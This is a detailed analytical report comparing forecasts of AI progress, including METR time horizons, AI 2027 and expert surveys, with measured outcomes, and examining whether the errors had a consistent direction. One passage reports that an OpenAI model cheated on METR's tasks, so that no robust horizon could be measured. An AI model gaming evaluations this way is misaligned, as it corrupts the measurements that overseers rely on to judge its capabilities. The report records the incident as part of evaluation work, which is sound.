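In METR's January figures, the new tasks stretched the estimated distance between GPT-4 and the models of 2025 but hardly changed the distances among the 2025 models. Seven models have estimates under both versions, and the same kind of regression on them gives a slope of 1.26. (Costa's figure is probably lower because it reflects METR's March correction.) Without the two GPT-4 models, the slope for the remaining five, all from 2025, is 1.03.

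How much of the apparent speed-up comes from the new version of the test depends on the period. The long-run trend is 1.9 doublings a year. From 2023 onwards, the old version gives 2.2 doublings a year and the new one 2.8, so the new version accounts for over 60% of the apparent speed-up. From 2024 onwards, the figures are 3.4 and 4.1, so the new version accounts for about a third. These shares are approximate because METR included slightly different models in the two versions.

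Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, the new tasks explain almost none of it:

| Test | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.5 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks, old testing program | 56 minutes | 289 minutes | 3.8 months |
| Old tasks, Inspect | 59 minutes | 270 minutes | 4.1 months |
| New tasks, Inspect | 60 minutes | 320 minutes | 3.7 months |

A government that had kept the old test would also have found that the seven-month trend was too slow.

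Evidence from outside version 1.1 supports this. In August 2025, months before the new tasks, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 135 days for that year, down from 185 in 2024. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the same idea to a separate machine-learning benchmark and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months from June 2023 to February 2026, with a 95% interval of 3.8 to 5.8 months, which excludes seven months. Its horizon for Opus 4.6 is 38 hours, compared with METR's 12, so the two tests agree much better on the rate of growth than on the length of the horizons.

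Some doublings may also be easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were barely harder for AI models. Improving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

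Some of the rapid growth from under four minutes (GPT-4) to an hour (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) may thus reflect this easy stretch. But the growth from one hour to 12 hours came after that stretch, where each doubling requires a larger improvement. Fithian's result therefore weakens the case for a speed-up in 2023 and 2024 and strengthens the case for one in 2025 and 2026.

### How far off could the estimates be?

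Few of METR's long tasks have reliable human timings. People had successfully completed only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more under timed conditions, and METR estimated the lengths of the others. The results for the best models depend mostly on these tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally.

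Even so, the whole interval for Opus 4.6 is above the 3.1 hours that the seven-month trend predicted. The interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 32 to 106 minutes, and starting from the top of it would raise the prediction to 5.5 hours, just inside the Opus 4.6 interval. But METR is unlikely to have underestimated one model's horizon that much while overestimating the other's, because the errors tend to go in the same direction. If METR happened to choose tasks that are easy for AI models, for example, its horizons would be too long for all the models. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the growth rate than in any single horizon.

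In a March note, METR (2026) tests how much other reasonable choices would change the result. The table applies these choices to Opus 4.6 and keeps Claude 3.7 Sonnet at one hour.

| Choice | Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimate | 12 hours | 3.2 months |
| Count every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours | 3.6 months |
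| Correct for errors in task lengths, central estimate (−30%) | 8.4 hours | 3.7 months |
| Use a different curve, largest reduction (−35%) | 7.8 hours | 3.8 months |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7.2 hours | 4.0 months |
| Correct for errors in task lengths, largest plausible reduction (−60%) | 4.8 hours | 5.0 months |

In the second row, the model's 50% horizon is shorter even though its record is better. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, and the formula can only account for this with a shallow curve, which stays above 50% until the tasks are very long. Without those failures, the curve falls more steeply, crossing 80% at longer tasks and 50% at shorter ones. The 80% horizon almost doubles, to over two hours.

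A task's length can easily be three times too long or too short when it is based on one person's attempt, and METR's own estimates can be off by a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are more likely to be ones whose length METR has overestimated, which inflates the horizons of models that can complete them.

For the private-only test, METR removed tasks with public descriptions, in case a model had seen them in training. Most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, mainly because the test excluded a few public research problems on which it had scored well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems, and METR considers the scores legitimate. Evidently, a few tasks can change a leading model's horizon by several hours.

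None of these changes alone brings the doubling time close to seven months. Combining the different curve, the private tasks and the central correction for task lengths would cut the horizon to about 3.3 hours, roughly what the trend predicted. But the adjustments overlap, so multiplying them would count some of the same error twice.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent check, reached a similar conclusion. It added the uncertainty in human timings to METR's analysis, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons were less stable. Including people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that some experts fail. The check could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter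 than they are and progress look slower.

### A test that ran out of tasks

Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, so the test can't distinguish models that complete nearly all of the shorter ones. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Metavert, the result for Mythos Preview had a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and METR described that result as the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks.

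On the seven-month trend, the best model would not have reached 16 hours until June 2027. METR doubled its number of long tasks in January 2026, but its February progress report (METR, 2026) already described the expanded set as nearly saturated.

A second problem arose in June, when METR could not produce a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on tasks, Metavert reports. METR checks successful attempts for cheating and has people review the suspicious ones. But if a model cheats often, its estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR treats those attempts.

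METR also tests only some models. By the summer it had published no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and it tells readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the best models. Because of these gaps and the ceiling, version 1.1 gives only a lower limit for 2026. That limit, 16 hours, is already about twice the 8.3 hours that the seven-month trend predicts for December, so the trend was too slow, though the size of the error at the end of the year is unknown.

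In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title includes the words "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some measures had kept improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

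### Are METR's tasks too tidy?

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a program that can check the result. Most paid work has neither, and it often depends on other people and on knowledge of earlier decisions. Critics argue that a horizon measured on METR's tasks exaggerates what agents can do in a real job.

METR largely accepts this point about the level. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent works, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length. METR later found that agents scored substantially lower when it judged the quality of the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. It also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

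METR replies that the growth rate holds even if the measured horizons don't carry over to real work. Performance on the messier half of the tasks improved about as fast as on the tidier half, with no sign of a plateau. Horizons in other fields also grew exponentially, though from different starting points. If messiness divides every horizon by the same number, agents reach a given horizon in real work later, but the doubling time doesn't change.

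Another reason to be careful with the level is that METR compared the agents with professionals who were new to each project. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the staff who maintained it, and the agents' results matched what the contractors' times would predict. A task that METR counts as two hours could therefore take an employee who already knows the project 7 to 24 minutes.

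Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, challenges METR's reply about the trend. Naam compares a projection of METR's chart with the length of task that agents complete in data OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI agents. The projection gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September 2026. That is 133 times Naam's central estimate for work inside OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the estimate for Google (about 9 minutes). Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the projection between June and October, so the gap widened.

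The comparison is indirect. Naam's source derived the 26.7-hour figure from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not from METR's tests, and the figure is far above the range in which those tests are reliable. The internal data cover a few months at two companies, and employees probably change what they ask of agents as the agents improve. If they start assigning harder problems of the same length, an agent's success rate can stay flat while its abilities grow. But measurement error alone can't explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. If the gap keeps widening, METR's trend will be a poor guide to how fast agents take over ordinary work.

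### The projection for 2027

The February 2026 Report's projection for 2027 uses the 80% horizon, which has grown more slowly than the 50% horizon. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was a little over an hour, about 11 times shorter than its 50% horizon, while earlier models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. METR thinks its curve makes the 80% figures too low, and other reasonable curves would up to double them.

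If agents followed Bengio and colleagues' path from 30 minutes to four hours in late 2027, they would reach one hour around September 2026. METR's result for Opus 4.6, published in the same month as the Report, was already about seven months ahead of that path. If the 80% horizon doubled every four months after that, it reached four hours in autumn 2026, a year earlier than projected. This estimate calls for caution because, in Fithian's analysis, further doublings become harder at about 30 minutes.

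On benchmark tasks, agents can probably already complete work lasting several hours with 80% success, so the projection looks too slow. In the everyday work that Naam describes, they can handle tasks of about ten minutes. Reaching four hours in that work by the end of 2027 would take between four and five doublings in little more than a year, but the seven-month trend would produce only two.

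## How did expert and scenario forecasts known to officials fare?

*AI 2027*, the best-known scenario to reach a senior official, predicted faster progress than occurred. Its authors estimated that AI progressed in 2025 at about 65% of the pace they had described, and raised that estimate to 70–90% in August 2026. Expert forecasts of AI models' test scores were more often too low. Most of these forecasters knew the measured trends and adjusted them for changes they expected. The adjustments improved some forecasts, but in other cases following the trend would have been more accurate.

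### Which forecasts reached officials

*AI 2027* is a story about AI development from 2025 to 2027 that includes many dates and numbers. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, published it in April 2025. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the forecaster Eli Lifland. In the story, a fictional company automates all of its programming and then, during 2027, develops superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

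US Vice President JD Vance almost certainly read *AI 2027*. In a podcast interview released on 21 May 2025, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025), he mentioned having read the paper by an earlier guest. Kokotajlo had been on Douthat's show to discuss the scenario, and Axios' *First look* (2026) identifies the paper as *AI 2027*. That doesn't mean Vance based any decision on it.

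Other officials knew the forecast too. The critic Gary Marcus reports in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry when Kokotajlo gave a later date. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026.

The UK government published its own expert judgements in October 2023 in *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, which drew on more than 50 experts. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) also wrote a set of scenarios for 2030, which departments have used widely, according to its *AI Scenarios 2030*. In 2026, GO-Science replaced them with five new ones, ranging from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off". Nobody can score the scenarios until 2030, and even then a set this broad will probably include one close to what happened.

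The 2026 International AI Safety Report also draws on expert forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which repeatedly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good record of predicting events).

No official document is known to cite the other forecasts below, so they are included only for comparison. One is a January 2026 forecast by METR's Ajeya Cotra. Cotra was due to brief senators that September, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, but there is no sign that the forecast was on the agenda.

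### How *AI 2027* did in its first year

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own forecasts in February 2026. They scored each numerical prediction by its pace, where 1x means on schedule, and combined the results.

The overall grade depends on how the 15 predictions are combined. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%, depending on the method, and the AI Futures Project settled on roughly 65%. Weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the predictions were about computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule. The AI Futures Project preferred the lower figure because it considers computing power a less important sign of progress than what AI models can do.

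| Prediction | *AI 2027* | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Fast |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | Fast |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion at the end of 2025 | About $20 billion | Slightly slow |
| 80% time horizon on coding tasks | Central path of the authors' model | 1.04x the predicted pace | Very small |

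The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was one of the least accurate. The best score at the time of writing was 72%, and the authors expected it to rise 13 points within months, but it rose only 2.5. OpenAI's valuation reached the forecast level about four months late. The company was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out, and the authors expected it to gain another $200 billion in two months, but it took six.

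Lifland and Kokotajlo also overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research, mostly because their starting estimate was too high. After they published the scenario, a METR trial found that AI tools from early 2025 had slowed open-source developers down. They then lowered their estimate for early 2025, and their new estimate for the end of the year was about the same as their original one for the start. AI tools did become more useful during the year, so this item's low grade partly reflects the high starting estimate.

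The forecast probably also overestimated how fast the largest training runs would grow. The authors' best guess was that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, though they called their uncertainty "extremely wide".

The 1.04x time-horizon figure in the table compares actual progress with the path that the authors' model should have produced. Alongside the scenario, the authors had shared a graph with an erroneous curve, and progress was only 0.66x as fast as that curve predicted. A reader in 2025 who relied on the graph would have expected much faster progress than occurred.

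Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. For example, companies advertised agents as personal assistants, which struggled to attract regular users, while coding agents took off. But the forecast put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and its authors now put the gap between the top US companies at zero to two months.

### The second grade

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Part of the change may come from a different list of predictions, since the update dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench one, and the late-2025 compute predictions. Removing a very slow item raises the average, while removing items that were mostly on schedule lowers it, so we can't tell from the two grades alone how much AI progress sped up.

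Their biggest numerical error in the new list was about public opinion. They expected AI to become a more prominent issue, but the survey they chose showed no change. They suspect they picked a poor measure.

The scenario also looks wrong about China in mid-2026. It has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects and making the acquisition of computing power a high priority. Lifland and colleagues, who say they are not China experts, think they would probably have heard if this had happened. They had also expected the leading US company to be secure against major criminal hacking groups, but they doubt that Anthropic or OpenAI has reached that level.

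The forecasters did better on the technical gap between the countries. They had forecast that the best Chinese models would be about six months behind, and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index suggest a gap of about four months. They think the index may understate the gap, because four months would imply that China already had a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview.

The scenario's predictions about China and security were probably the most relevant to a vice president, and a trend line can't provide such predictions. They were also among the scenario's weaker ones.

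### Does 65% of the pace mean a two-year delay?

Progress at 65% to 75% of the pace in *AI 2027* would delay the scenario's date for full automation of coding by less than a year. The scenario puts that milestone around the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, it would take about 32 months (21 ÷ 0.65) and arrive in late 2027. At 75%, it would take 28 months and arrive in summer 2027.

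These dates assume that the rest of the scenario unfolds at the same relative speed, but keeping that pace would be harder after 2025. In the scenario's model, AI agents reach an 80% time horizon of 120 hours, or about three working weeks, by the end of 2026. METR measured a little over one hour for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. The horizon would have to double about every six weeks to reach 120 hours by December.

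If the 80% horizon doubled every four months after February, it would be about six hours by the end of the year. The much higher projection that Naam criticises, 26.7 hours in September, would grow to a little over 50 hours at the same rate. The scenario's figure is therefore probably 2 to 20 times too high, even though the same path was almost exactly right a year earlier.

The authors also expected later dates than the story gave. At the time, Lifland's median date for a superhuman AI programmer was 2030. Over 2025 the authors moved their dates later, which prompted Krishnan's complaint. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved them earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo's median date for when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones went from late 2029 to mid-2028.

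Marcus had called the scenario "a work of fiction" when it came out. That fairly describes its format, and treating 2027 as a firm date was a mistake. But the story came with numbers that the authors could and did check. Officials who were told "2027" in the spring of 2025 should also have been told how far apart the authors' own dates were.

### What the official reports based their claim on

In the January 2025 report, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the pace of AI progress was "often surpassing the expectations of AI experts on widely used metrics". The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* has almost the same sentence but ends with "some metrics". Neither report cites a forecast or survey to support the claim.

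Both then give the example of MATH, a set of mathematics problems that range from school exercises to competition level. AI models scored about 5% when researchers released it in 2021, and OpenAI's o1 scored 94.8% three years later. Progress was very fast, but the scores alone can't show that it was faster than experts expected. The January volume does include one real surprise. Bengio added a note at the last minute saying that OpenAI's o3 had just done well on a test of abstract reasoning that he and many other experts had thought was out of reach.

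The claim is nevertheless correct, and better evidence for it already existed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, organised in mid-2021. Professional forecasters underestimated future scores on MATH and on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and AI experts underestimated progress by even more. Machine learning researchers surveyed in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, also underestimated progress.

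MATH also shows why such scores are hard to predict. According to the interim report, GPT-4 scored about 42.5% at first, and researchers later raised this to 84.3% with better ways of using the same model. Training compute was the same in both cases, so nobody could have used it to predict the increase.

Experts' long-range forecasts have also moved. Sarma and colleagues report that in one large survey the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey conducted the year before. The median date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years, from 2164 to 2116. The shift shows that officials could not have relied much on any one of these forecasts, though it doesn't prove that the earlier ones were wrong, because the predicted dates have not arrived. Different wordings of the same definition can also change the forecast date by 10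 to 15 years.

The 2026 edition of the Report is better supported because it cites specific predictions. Bengio and colleagues used the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the panel's ninth round of questions.

The panel gave even odds that AI models would solve 55% of a set of FrontierMath problems by 2027, which looks cautious. The best FrontierMath score rose from 24% to about 41% during 2025. If the forecast and these scores cover similar problems, the best score had to rise another 14 points to reach 55%, which would take about ten months at the 2025 rate.

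### What 421 forecasters expected of 2025

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the best recent comparison of predictions and outcomes, a survey by AI Digest. The 421 participants were mostly early in their careers and expected very rapid progress. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The sample therefore represents people who already take fast AI progress seriously, not experts in general.

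The table shows their median forecasts for the end of 2025. The last column is the actual gain divided by the predicted gain, so a figure above 100% means progress was faster than expected. For three of the tests, the starting score includes o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

| Test | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual gain as a share of predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
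| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |

Two of the forecasts were almost exactly right. The largest error was on Cybench, and forecasters' written explanations suggest two causes. Some based their forecasts on how hard the tasks seemed instead of extending the trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, because good results on hacking tasks would attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench, forecasters expected companies to keep optimising their models for the test, and knew scores on many tests rise quickly from 70% to near the maximum. Epoch AI finds these arguments sensible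 and can't fully explain why the score stopped short of 90%.

People who expected human-level AI before 2030 made bolder predictions about the tests than those who expected it later. Their predictions were slightly less accurate overall, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The errors were larger for revenue and public opinion than for the tests. Forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

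The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. Many had focused on whether a model could invent a new threat. OpenAI's definition also covers a model that gives meaningful help to people with basic training, and forecasters underestimated how soon that would happen. This error is more serious for a government than a wrong forecast of a test score, because the rating concerns a risk it would need to prepare for.

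### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Cotra came third in that survey, so the forecast for 2026 came from someone with a good record. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best AI agents would have a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours.

The starting point was METR's estimate of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Extending the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours. Cotra thought that progress might have accelerated recently and added a few hours to allow for it. The forecast works out to one doubling every six months:

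| Assumed doubling time | 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months (trend since 2019) | 19 hours |
| 6 months (Cotra's median) | 24 hours |
| 4.7 months (METR's estimate from 2024 models) | 36 hours |
| 3.1 months (Cotra's revised guess) | 100 hours |

In February METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra withdrew the forecast in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). Cotra argued that it was no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of such rapid progress, and guessed a new horizon of more than 100 hours.

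Cotra also relied on evidence besides the 12-hour estimate. METR's collection had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. In other demonstrations, AI agents had built a web browser and a compiler from very precise instructions, work that would take a person weeks or months.

Cotra also suspects that very long tasks may not be much harder than long ones. A month of programming can often be split into smaller pieces connected by a plan, while a one-hour bug fix usually can't. If agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks, teams of them might make progress on projects of almost any length. Cotra doubts this will fully work, since people on a large project benefit from understanding the whole, but the possibility makes any upper limit on the forecast hard to defend.

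We can't score either number because both exceed the 16-hour limit of METR's tests. But Cotra's reason for withdrawing the first forecast was sound. The first adjustment went in the right direction but was too small, because it stayed close to a seven-year average when the most recent models were already well above that average.

### When did judgement beat the trend?

*AI 2027* did better than the official documents on time horizons in 2025. In its model, each doubling came faster than the last, and the result was within a few per cent of the measured pace. The Report's seven-month trend was too slow. By the end of 2026, though, the assumption of ever-faster doublings had probably made the scenario's path too fast.

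The timelines model behind *AI 2027* gave December 2028 as its median date for a superhuman programmer, and Lifland added more than a year for mistakes and obstacles that the model might have missed. Lifland now thinks the later date looks more accurate, although no such programmer exists yet.

The UK government's experts judged in 2023 that a few companies with enough resources would build the leading models, and that open-source models would "almost certainly" keep improving behind them. A trend line for the largest models doesn't cover either judgment, and both were still true in 2026. *Situational Awareness*, a widely read essay from 2024, predicted that open-source models would fade. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of the essay's major predictions and rates only this one as clearly wrong, with three on track and four undecided.

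In cybersecurity, the survey's forecasters and the UK government's own testers both underestimated progress. The forecasters underestimated Cybench scores partly because they ignored the trend, while the testers, at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), made a similar error even though they extended one. By February 2026, AISI had cut its estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks from eight months to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

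The survey's revenue forecasts were also too low. Many forecasters started from a figure that was several months out of date and assumed that revenue would keep growing two- to threefold a year. Even from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion, threefold growth would have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew 4.8-fold, so neither a better baseline nor a more careful reading of the trend would have made the forecasts accurate.

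The newest forecasts combine the two methods more openly. Lifland and colleagues now estimate how much AI speeds up programming at AI companies, subtract one, and assume that the result doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a speed-up of 2x today, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20x at the point where AI can replace all human programmers. The time left is then

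log2((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Starting from August 2026, the formula gives spring 2028. It is a plain extrapolation, but its inputs are judgements. Staff surveys at Anthropic put the current speed-up at 4x, while a METR study found 1.04x to 1.2x, which is probably an underestimate. The formula gives spring 2030 if the speed-up is 1.04x, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest possible value.

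## Did the errors run in one direction?

The projections for training compute, model counts and text shortages were mostly too fast, while the projection for AI agents was much too slow. Four related families of projections are too few to show a general bias. Several of the projections that seem too fast might also turn out to be accurate if AI companies published their figures.

### The scores side by side

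The table gives the ratio of outcome to projection or, for predicted dates, the time between the predicted and actual dates. Confidence refers only to the direction of the error.

| Projection | Projected | Outcome | Ratio or gap | Direction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run by end of 2026, from GPT-4 | 100x | About 62x | 0.62 | Fast | Low |
| Same, from the largest model of 2023 | 100x | About 26x | 0.26 | Fast | Medium |
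| Efficiency gain in training by end of 2026 | 3x to 20x | 7x to 27x | In range or above | On time or slow | Low |
| First model above 10^26 FLOP | 2024 | February 2025 | 2 to 8 months | Fast | High |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP, start of 2027 | 30 | 7 known | 0.23 | Fast | Low |
| High-quality text runs out | Before 2026 | Not by December 2026 | At least 11 months | Fast | High |
| Largest training set, December 2026 | 136 trillion tokens | 36 trillion disclosed | 0.26 | Fast | Low |
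| 50% time horizon, February 2026 | 3.1 hours | 12 hours | 3.9 | Slow | High |
| 50% time horizon, November 2026 | 8 hours | About 40 hours | 5 | Slow | Medium |

The last row goes beyond the 16-hour ceiling of METR's earlier tests. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR found in its November update that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The fivefold ratio is less certain than the February result because Faisal relays part of this from another news outlet and METR had changed its tasks again.

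No government document is known to cite the forecast of 30 models. Excluding it would not change the direction of the threshold errors, because the first model above 10^26 FLOP also came later than projected.

The direction of the error is least certain for compute. If we treat the tenfold margin of error on measured growth as a 90% interval and assume normally distributed errors on a log scale, the chance that the projection overstated growth is about 64% with GPT-4 as the baseline and 84% with Gemini Ultra.

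The conclusion that the time-horizon projection was too low is much more secure. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error in METR's human timings could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Dividing the February figure by 2.3 gives 5.2 hours, which is still well above the projected 3.1 hours.

### What can four families prove?

The rows belong to four families: compute, thresholds, text and time horizons. In a sign test, we ignore the size of the errors and work out how often chance alone would produce a split at least this lopsided. If fast and slow errors are equally likely, the probability that n independent families all err the same way is

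p = 2 × (1/2)^n

The factor of 2 is there because the families could all be fast or all be slow. With four families, p is 0.125, so all four would agree by chance one time in eight. Researchers usually want p below 0.05, which would take at least six families that all agree. The actual split is three fast and one slow, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven 62.5% of the time.

A narrower hypothesis is that projections of inputs and shortages were too fast, while projections of capabilities were too slow. All four families fit this pattern, but the probability that all four would fit either it or its reverse by chance is again 0.125. The evidence is even weaker than that, because the hypothesis came from looking at the results.

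The families also aren't independent. Epoch AI supplied the data for compute, thresholds and text. The number of models above a threshold depends heavily on the size of the largest run, and Villalobos and colleagues used compute growth to project how much text developers would want. If those three count as one family, only two families remain, and two families would err in the same direction half the time by chance.

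Time horizons may depend on compute too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models an agent's time horizon as a function of training compute multiplied by the efficiency of training methods. It assumes that methods improve through experiments, which also need compute. Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In the model, this means that their growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons.

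To check this, they compared models of different sizes within two open-weight families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They fitted a single slope between the logarithms of compute and time horizon, letting each combination of family and test have its own starting level. That slope explained 91% of the remaining variation across 30 data points. They don't consider this result decisive because it comes from only two families and the line seems to flatten for the largest models.

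If compute and time horizons were tightly linked, their projections should have erred in the same direction, but they erred in opposite directions. This is an imperfect test, because the model covers all the compute a company uses for research and training, which can grow even when its largest training run doesn't. OpenAI's total compute capacity grew 4.5-fold in 2025, up from 3.7-fold in 2024, but that acceleration is small compared with the near doubling in the pace of time-horizon growth, so something other than compute probably contributed.

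### Does the pattern hold elsewhere?

Some inputs grew at least as fast as projected. OpenAI's total computing capacity kept pace with growth of 4x a year. Bengio and colleagues estimated how much electricity the largest training runs of 2030 would need, then sharply raised that estimate within a year. The increase suggests that the earlier range was too low, though the new estimate is also a projection.

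The evidence on capabilities is also mixed. In AI Digest's survey of 421 forecasters, the median forecast was too low for four of five tests and too high for the other. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance 37.5% of the time, and two of the four low forecasts were within a few per cent of the outcome. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on most of its capability measures in 2025. These forecasts were judgements, so they provide little evidence about plain trend lines, but they count against the claim that people always underestimate what AI will be able to do.

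The Epoch Capabilities Index provides a check on trend lines besides METR's time horizons. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, more than the earlier trend for reasoning models implied. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and at 14 points a year the best score would have reached about 168 by November. Fable 5.2 was therefore five or six months ahead of that trend. This error is much smaller than the one for time horizons, but the trend again underestimated the pace of progress.

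### Averages that hide a change of pace

A long average responds slowly when growth speeds up. Epoch AI found that growth in its capabilities index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons accelerated by 40% that October. METR's original trend covered about 72 months, from early 2019 to early 2025, and only about four of them came after the October change. Four months at a 40% faster pace raise a 72-month average by about 2%, too little to notice.

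Forecasters who had spotted the change would have used a doubling time of five months instead of seven. For Claude Opus 4.6, this would have raised the projection from 3.1 hours to 4.9, but METR measured 12. On a logarithmic scale, missing the change accounts for about a third of the error in the 3.1-hour projection.

Much of the rest probably came from a later acceleration that no average of past data could have included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The main finding is that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to the research probably explains most of the increase. The model by Whitfill and colleagues excludes this kind of feedback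 because it assumes that compute is the only limit on research.

Long averages can also hide a slowdown, and Epoch AI's estimate of 5x a year for training compute may be hiding one. Projections based on long averages miss the most recent change in growth, whether it is a speedup or a slowdown, so the errors don't generally run in one direction.

### Working round a shortage

Forecasts of a shortage may tend to predict it too early, because they give companies a reason to prevent it. It is hard to tell how much of developers' work on filtering, repetition and synthetic data was a response to the expected shortage of training text, since better filtering also makes models cheaper to train. The 2022 forecast would have predicted the shortage too early anyway, because it underestimated how useful ordinary web pages are for training.

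Data other than text is plentiful. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues estimate that there are about 10^13 tokens of high-quality public text, 10^15 to 10^16 tokens of video, and up to 10^17 tokens a year of data from internet-connected sensors. Even if a token of video were worth only 1% as much as a token of text, the video would still be worth at least as much as the text.

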